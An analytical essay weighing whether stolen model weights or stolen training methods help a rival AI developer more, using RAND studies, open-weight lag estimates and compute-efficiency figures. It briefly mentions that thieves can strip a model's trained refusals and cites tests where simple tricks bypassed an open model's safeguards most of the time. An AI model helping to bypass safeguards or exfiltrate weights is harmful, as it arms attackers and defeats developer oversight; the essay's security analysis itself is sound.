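# Stolen Training Methods or Stolen Model Weights: Which Gives a Rival AI Developer More?

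## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and why is its value disputed?

A competitor might want to steal two things from a company that develops large AI models. The first is the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. The second is the unpublished knowledge of how to produce such models cheaply and well. Security researchers and writers on the AI competition between the United States and China disagree about which loss would help a rival more, and the answer affects how AI companies should spend their security budgets.

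### How developers make a model

Building a large AI model requires compute (specialised chips and time on them), data, and methods. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the connections slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting connection strengths, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

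The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean the data. The first large training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards it for good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a lot of skilled labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it needs its own chips.

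A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a model: its architecture (the layout of the network), data preparation, numerical settings and order of training stages. Much of any recipe is common knowledge. The valuable parts are the algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge that makes AI training or use more efficient or more capable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call such knowledge "algorithmic insight" and sort it by where it applies. Some insights improve pre-training, such as a better architecture or a new way of filtering data at scale. Others improve post-training, make a trained model cheaper to run, or get better answers out of it. The researchers exclude weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

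Until about 2025, most gains in AI capability came from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. More of a leading model's advantage may therefore now lie in techniques, which a thief can take without taking the model.

### A file and an idea

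In an earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) assumed that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) take up terabytes of storage. RAND considered this an advantage for the defender, because copying such a large file is easier to notice or block.

A thief who does get the file out has a working model at once. The main remaining expense is inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. At that price, the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy about 16 trillion tokens of output. This comparison somewhat overstates the thief's advantage today, because newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps and so use more compute on each question, but running a model still costs far less than training one. The thief also escapes the developer's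 monitoring and can remove the model's trained refusals with some further training.

Some secrets can fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes, roughly one 300-millionth of a terabyte. Experts at their workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could for example have leaked through an overheard phone call. Other secrets are far less portable. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a complete training recipe is scattered across code, documents and the memories of the people who built it.

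But this kind of knowledge produces nothing until someone uses it, and using a pre-training secret requires paying for a large training run. A thief can benefit sooner from post-training or inference tricks by trying them on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download.

Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, whereas stolen methods do not include the weights. RAND thought that a thief might work out a model's architecture from the structure of the weights file. The thief can also train another model on the stolen model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

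### How the dispute arose

RAND's 2024 work on the security of AI companies concentrated on weights for two reasons. First, weights combine compute, data and methods, so reproducing them requires all three, while someone who steals them needs only the architecture and some chips for inference. Second, weights are easier to protect. A company can put them behind interfaces that let staff and customers use a model without reading the whole file. It cannot do the same for an architecture, which many researchers and engineers have to know and could remember after leaving. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, in which case the company never had exclusive control of it.

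The feasibility argument concerns what a defender can do, so it is no reason to think that a thief gains less from methods than from weights. If anything, it implies that methods are easier to steal.

Sella Nevo, that report's lead author, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief who takes the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are counted. Rodriguez objected that a newer model will soon overtake the stolen one. Nevo granted that this matters where the worry is competition between countries, though he thought the theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. He was most concerned about someone using a dangerous model to do something terrible, in which case it makes no difference that the developer has a better model a few months later.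 That concern is a strong reason to guard weights, but it has little to do with how much a competing developer gains from them.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that securing algorithmic secrets was "arguably even more important right now" than securing weights. In his view, GPT-4 would not help the Chinese government much without the methods used to build it. American labs were developing the methods for the next generation of models, which would have to get past what he called the data wall, the point at which more compute stops helping because text runs short. He argued that rivals had kept up until then because labs published nearly everything, but the leading labs had since stopped, so secrecy could open a real gap. He guessed that the stolen secrets would be worth at least a tenfold larger computing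 cluster to China.

Aschenbrenner said "right now" because he expected the order to change once a model could do AI research, and he most feared the theft of such a model's weights. He thought secrets needed protection first, as companies were already developing the important ones and a leaked idea cannot be taken back. He also wanted work on weight security to begin immediately because it would take years. His disagreement with RAND was partly about timing and partly about the threat, since he was thinking about a state trying to build its own frontier models and Nevo was thinking mostly about misuse.

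RAND returned to the subject on 20 July 2026 with the study of algorithmic insights, which Nevo co-authored. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to successive models and adapt it to their own infrastructure. They conclude that this makes certain insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

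The RAND researchers' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who stole the core of this technique before its inventors described it publicly could have made every later language model of their own much more usable, with gains that compounded from one generation to the next, though the theft would not have given them a model to run. The example favours the case for the value of stolen methods, since few techniques matter so much, and the thief's lead would have shrunk once the method was public. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that innovations have a shelf life, with some giving an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years.

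They add that a recipe is worth something only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without those resources could sell it to someone better equipped. They also expressly decline to quantify the harm from any particular theft, so their ranking of insights above single models is a judgement that leaves open how large the difference is.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in the same month, still makes the case for weights. It describes them as the end product of a developer's entire investment and warns that an adversary who stole them could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". RAND's study makes a similar claim about insights, whose theft "could compress years of AI progress". The two claims cannot both be taken at face value for every thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the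 best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A rival that can already download and use those open-weight models would struggle to gain years from stolen weights, though this may not be true of a less capable thief.

### The public record

Actual cases do little to settle the dispute. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND called these leaks, a broader term than theft.

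Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, come closer to theft. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. 林 (2026) recounts in *警惕AI資安風險* that the company at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026) for a limited set of accounts. 林 specifies that the incomplete models were model weights. In the second breach, on 24 October, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider.

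*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) explains that "secrets" in that notice means the keys and passwords that give people and programs access to systems. The word does not refer to training methods. Investigators attributed the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and 林 links the affair to the black market in resold access to AI models, so the intruders may have cared more about free computing than about weights. None of these reports lists a leading developer's model among the losses. In the first breach, intruders did reach unpublished weights, but these were unfinished and belonged to a hosting company's customers.

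Claims that secrets have been stolen go well beyond the public evidence. Aschenbrenner's essay cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking important AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and he suspects that much more has been stolen. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China receives nightly downloads of all American AI research and code, but the essay gives no public evidence for this. Ideas can leak through conversations, which leave no entry in a server log, so one would expect fewer confirmed cases of stolen ideas than of stolen files even if ideas leak far more often.

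### A leader and a rival

The record cannot settle the question, so a simple hypothetical case is useful. In it, a rival is six months behind a leading lab and has a tenth of its compute. All the figures are illustrative.

Suppose a rival six months behind the leader steals the leader's newest weights. If it has the chips to run them, it immediately has a model as good as the best in the world. But if the six-month lag holds, its own researchers would have reached that level half a year later, and by then the leader will have moved on. By this rough estimate, the theft gives the rival a one-time gain of six months.

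Now suppose the rival steals the leader's training methods instead. A better method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the rival's, the rival starts with a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute (a tenth of the compute times a third of the efficiency). The theft triples that to a tenth, which is still too little to match the leader's largest run, and the rival must train a model before it benefits. But the stolen methods also help with its next model, and perhaps the one after that.

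Whether the weights or the recipe is worth more to a rival depends on the assumptions. The weights are worth more if their depreciation rate, the share of their value lost each year, is low, as it would be if the frontier slowed down or the rival were further behind. The recipe is worth more if the compute multiplier is ten instead of three. Its value also depends on persistence, meaning how long the stolen methods help before the rival would have found them anyway or better ones replace them. Both depend on the rival's computing resources too. A rival with no training cluster can do little with a pre-training secret except sell it, and one with only enough chips to serve a few thousand users can't serve more than that, however good the stolen weights are.

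## How quickly do stolen weights lose their value?

The estimate that stolen weights would gain the rival six months assumed that its only alternative was its own research. But it can also wait for another company to release an equally good open-weight model and download that. Once that model is out, the thief has little that others lack. Stolen weights also lose value as better methods reduce the cost of training an equal model from scratch. For most thieves, the release of an open-weight model probably matters first, since nobody needs to spend $100 million training a model they can download.

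### Waiting for an equal download

Researchers measure a capability lag by taking an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests, and counting the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for major open releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Several earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind at launch.

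Other general measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The lag has mostly been longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

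AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second was a simulated attack on a whole network. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan.

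*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gave Epoch AI's estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. According to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the model scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

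The estimates of the cyber gap differ partly because of how the lag was counted, so they don't show that the gap narrowed by July and widened again by October. Epoch's researchers counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was older than that. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the lag at release was about five months, well inside AISI's range.

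The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, ahead of Fable 5.1 (53), a model it only matched in Raschka's comparison. Open models also don't always do worst on hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, but similar on cyber to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models trailed by about seven months.

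How long stolen weights stay valuable also depends on when in the release cycle the thief takes them. By Raschka's dates, someone who stole Claude Fable 5 on its release day in June 2026 would have had a better model than any free alternative for up to 148 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day in September would have had that advantage for 64 days.

The hypothetical rival, six months behind the leader, can therefore already download a model that is perhaps four months behind. By the same rough estimate, stealing the leader's newest weights would gain the rival four months of general capability instead of six.

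### The cost of training an equal model

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress, which is how fast better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute, may well be slower. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the recent rate, including post-training, was far higher, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

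Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. He divided the index into levels five points apart. For each level, he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold per year, which means the compute needed halves about every two months.

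As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older one, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That reduction in compute is close to what the 60-fold rate predicts.

The estimates for individual levels, though, range from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. After weighing other work, Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 200-fold. He gave no weight to the top four levels, which had only one or two record-setting models each, all released in August or September 2025. Those were the most capable models of the time, so the replacement rate is least certain for the models a thief would most want.

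Critics objected that the benchmarks may overstate the abilities of newer models, whose developers could train for them, and that some test questions may have leaked into training data. They also objected that the index leans towards skills, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone was training for in 2023. An old model can therefore score poorly only because its developers had other aims, making it seem that a later model matched it with very few resources.

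Inefficient early models can also distort the result. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ training calculations. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January with about 86 times less compute. But GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August 2025, with an estimated seven or eight times less compute than Grok 4. Methods surely did not improve that much in a month, so much of the 86-fold saving probably reflects an inefficient starting point. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also speculative. Scher reran his analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics suspected were inefficient. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

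Another objection is that Scher counted only training compute, even though he scored reasoning models at their highest setting, where they use the most tokens. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from shifting costs from the developer's training run to the user. In his comparison of the Alibaba models, the newer and smaller one was more expensive to use because it needed so many more tokens. Scher thought this mattered little for dangerous uses, where a single success may cost only tens of dollars, but it matters a good deal for a rival that wants to sell AI services.

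These objections justify discounting the 60-fold figure, but they don't justify using the threefold one instead, because it leaves out post-training. Even a sceptic who thought Scher's method overstated progress expected it to show a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

Suppose a leading model's training compute cost $500 million. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, matching the model after *t* years costs $500 million divided by *r* to the power *t*. The table shows this cost for three values of *r*. These figures are illustrative and assume that the price of compute stays constant.

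| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (older estimate, pre-training only) | $380 million | $289 million | $167 million |
| 16-fold (Scher's median) | $250 million | $125 million | $31 million |
| 60-fold (Scher's weighted average) | $180 million | $65 million | $8 million |

So after six months the stolen weights save between $65 million and $289 million in compute, plus the cost of staff, data and failed experiments.

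The costs in the table are also for a developer that trains the replacement with the best methods available at the time. A rival whose methods are a third as efficient would pay three times as much, or about $866 million after six months at the threefold rate. Stolen weights are therefore worth more to a developer that is behind on methods, and stealing methods would reduce what that developer could gain from weights.

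### Weights that keep their value longer

All of this suggests that stolen weights lose value over time, and I think that's right for a publicly released, general-purpose model. But the lags are measured from the day the public could first use a closed model, and Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer tests a model internally for three months before release, a thief who takes it at the start of testing gets those three months in addition to the measured lag.

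A rival's general lag can greatly understate what it would gain by stealing weights for an ability that the developer deliberately restricts. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In July, American and British government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20 such successes. Yet by Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release.

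That advantage did not last long either. In late September, five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if its own safeguards look better by comparison.

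Other evidence partly supports this. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser, which had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six versions. These cost about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But in October GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index. By that measure, stolen Mythos weights would have kept some of their advantage for more than six months.

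Some thieves may also be unable or unwilling to use the best open models, which are Chinese. A military or intelligence service might fear hidden behaviour in a model from a hostile country, and a company might face legal limits. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Stolen weights therefore keep their value nearly three months longer for a thief who avoids Chinese models. A Chinese developer, the thief that American writers worry about most, wouldn't get this extra time, and a company too cautious to download a Chinese model seems unlikely to run a stolen American one.

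More important, how long stolen weights stay exclusive depends on a few companies continuing to give their best models away. Z.ai's two-week delay over GLM-5.3 was short, but it shows that a developer may hesitate to publish a sufficiently dangerous model. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, thieves could no longer count on a free equivalent within months, and the value of stolen weights would again depend on the cost of training a replacement.

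### The cost of running a stolen model

Another argument that weights are losing value concerns the compute needed to use them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much compute to answer each question. By Ord's rule of thumb, that increase in inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more pre-training would.

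In that scenario, a thief who takes the weights avoids only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord assumed falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. The thief still has to pay for the inference that makes the model so capable. Anyone running it at the scale of a leading AI company would spend much more on inference than the original developer spent on training.

Part of this scenario has come true, since developers now get more of their gains from extra compute at the time of use. But training compute has also grown past GPT-4's level. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are that GPT-5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 and Grok 4 more than 20 times as much. So the value of not having to train a model has not shrunk as it would in Ord's scenario.

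How much the running costs matter depends on what the thief wants. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.6. A criminal or an intelligence agency could easily afford that, but a million jobs of that size would cost a rival $85 million. Ord's argument therefore applies most strongly to a competing developer with many customers.

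Such a developer might even prefer a free model. The same 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. These are the companies' advertised prices, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would pay to run the models on its own chips.

Ord's assumption that inference now accounts for most spending is harder to check, because developers rarely publish how they divide their chips between training and serving customers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but growth in either use could explain that. They also note that inference performance can improve much faster than the raw speed of the chips suggests, which makes each answer cheaper for a thief with access to new hardware and weakens Ord's case somewhat.

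Ord expected the effects to be more ambiguous if developers used the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model work on a problem at length, keep the best results and train the next model to produce them directly. Anyone who steals the next model's weights then gets the benefit of that computing without paying for it. Since developers have been putting more effort into post-training, some of the growth in inference has probably made weights more valuable to steal.

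## How much compute is a stolen training recipe worth?

A rival that steals a training recipe still has to train a model with it, so one way to value the theft is by how many extra chips would have helped the rival as much. In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that American secrets would help China as much as having at least ten times as many chips. That figure is probably right only if the leader's methods are a year or two ahead. For a lead of six months, the same reasoning gives a factor of about two or three, and less if published papers already describe many of the improvements.

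### Turning methods into chips

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is the number of calculations in a training run and A is the efficiency of the training methods relative to a baseline.

To measure a compute multiplier, a lab trains models of different sizes with the old method, plots their scores against the compute each one used, and then does the same with the new method. If the old method needs 3 × 10²¹ calculations to reach a score that the new method reaches with 10²¹, the multiplier is three. On the graph, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves. It can vary with the amount of compute because some methods help large training runs more than small ones.

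Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress in this area every few months, and urges them to publish the data. Until they do, outsiders have to infer that progress from each released model's test score, release date and estimated training compute. The compute estimate is often little better than a guess.

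### Aschenbrenner's calculation

Aschenbrenner started from a trend of efficiency growing about 3.2-fold, or half an order of magnitude, a year. He expected further, unquantified gains from "unhobbling", his word for techniques that let a model use more of the ability it already has. He also expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets. On the efficiency trend alone, a two-year lead would be a tenfold advantage and a four-year lead a hundredfold one, which matches his estimate that the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold.

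Suppose training methods become *g* times as efficient every year, and the rival's methods are *t* years behind the leader's. The leader's A is then *g* to the power *t* times the rival's. Stealing the recipe closes that gap, so the rival's effective compute rises as if it had multiplied its number of chips by that factor. The table shows this factor for several rates of progress.

| Yearly progress in methods | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 1-year lead | Value of a 2-year lead | Lead needed for a tenfold gain |
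|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 7.1 times | 50 times | 2,500 times | 7 months |

Doubling the lead squares the recipe's value as a compute multiplier, so the claim depends on how long the lead is. Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is fine, but he was forecasting that secrecy would create a lead of years, whereas the lags in the previous section were mostly between two and seven months.

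Those lags can understate the lead in methods, because a lab has a recipe before it releases the model. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pre-training loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, better than the 0.243 of Opus 5.5, which the company released in September. A spy inside the company in August could therefore have had roughly a month's start on anyone watching its releases. If methods improve sixfold a year, adding one month to a six-month lead raises the recipe's value from 2.4 to 2.8 times as much compute.

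A rival's lag in capability can also overstate the leader's advantage in methods, since the rival may be behind only because it has fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the leader's effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. A rival with identical methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about eight months behind.

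The hypothetical rival is only six months behind, so on these assumptions it has nothing to gain from the leader's recipe. It might still have worse methods if it had distilled the leader's models, or if it put a larger share of its chips into its main training run than the leader. Suppose the rival's methods are six months out of date but distillation hides the gap. At sixfold annual progress, it has about a 24th of the leader's effective compute, and the stolen recipe raises that to a tenth.

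### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 covers pre-training up to 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

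*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, or even months, because models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model that puts the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model on one scale, so they could compare AI models that had never taken the same test.

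In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates of the rate of progress for Epoch AI. With their margins of error, the estimates for pre-training ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between twofold and 50-fold. He also described a simpler check, based on two models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a knowledge test, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

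Scher at MIRI found higher rates, of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which would make a recipe with a six-month lead worth up to nearly eight times the compute. These rates measure catch-up progress, which is faster partly because a developer that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a better one. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the figure for a thief who wants to reach the frontier should be lower. It is hard to tell how much lower, because most of the other estimates also rely partly on how little compute new models need to match old ones.

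Ho also discusses an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill to one of Ho's own papers. Whitfill pointed out that the paper wrongly treats all labs as having equally good methods at any given date, and that progress might be up to nine times slower without that assumption. The assumption is especially unhelpful for valuing a stolen recipe, because if every lab had the same methods, none would gain by stealing them.

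### How much of the progress is secret?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences between labs directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

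log-odds of the score = constant + *b* × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures improvements that the whole field shared. The developer effect captures what one company does better across all its models, including its private techniques and datasets. The remainder is specific to a single model.

In the fitted equation, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so an effect of size *x* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power *x*/0.79. The period effect for the latest models was 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so this gain is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimates. A rival doesn't need to steal any of this gain, because other developers already have it.

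The differences between developers are closer to what a thief wants. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjusting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from specialisation, but it still suggests that a thief needs to know which of a lab's recipes to take.

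The study is least informative about the labs whose training methods are most worth stealing. Its estimates imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but neither result is statistically significant. OpenAI could have been anywhere from less efficient than the small developers to hundreds of times more efficient.

A Chinese lab would care more about how OpenAI's methods compare with its own. The ratios of the estimates for all 809 models put OpenAI at 4.6 times the efficiency of DeepSeek and 1.5 times that of Alibaba's Qwen team. With only the 122 models from major developers, the ratios fall to 1.9 for DeepSeek and 0.8 for Qwen, which would make Alibaba slightly more efficient than OpenAI. So the data do not show that a recipe from OpenAI would have been worth ten times the compute to either Chinese developer, though they don't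 rule it out.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of a frontier model's performance to compute. They compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they assumed had used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds of GPT-4.5's score were 2.5 higher. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies' methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. The gain from the difference in methods is equivalent to using a little over twice the compute.

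Secret methods mattered more for models trained with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and secret methods contributed about as much to that as shared progress did. If the same even split held at the frontier, a sixfold yearly gain would be the product of two gains of about 2.4-fold, one from secrets and one from methods everyone has. Six months of secrets would then be worth as much as having about 1.6 times the compute.

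### Why Anthropic credits methods instead

Kaplan gave nearly the opposite account, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. Mertens and colleagues used a figure about 40 times higher for GPT-4.5, which was released in early 2025.

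Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, its recipe would be worth stealing even for another leading lab.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the website LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ calculations. The claim also concerns only one company, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still described AI progress in general as dominated by scale. If compute grows fivefold and methods improve sixfold each year, methods contribute about 53% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so neither dominates by much.

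The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, largely because of reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute the models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, before most of the later growth in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as other models'.

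The choice of GPT-4.5 as the best model of early 2025 probably matters too. It was an unusually large model without reasoning training. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, in which GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 despite practically identical pre-training loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. A study that took o1 as the frontier model would have given much more credit to post-training methods. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses and scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Some of these gains came from compute spent on reinforcement learning rather than from better methods.

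Mertens and colleagues also relied mainly on one exam. When they repeated the analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Scale still explained nearly three quarters of frontier performance, but a stolen recipe may be worth more for skills that developers have deliberately trained, such as mathematics and programming.

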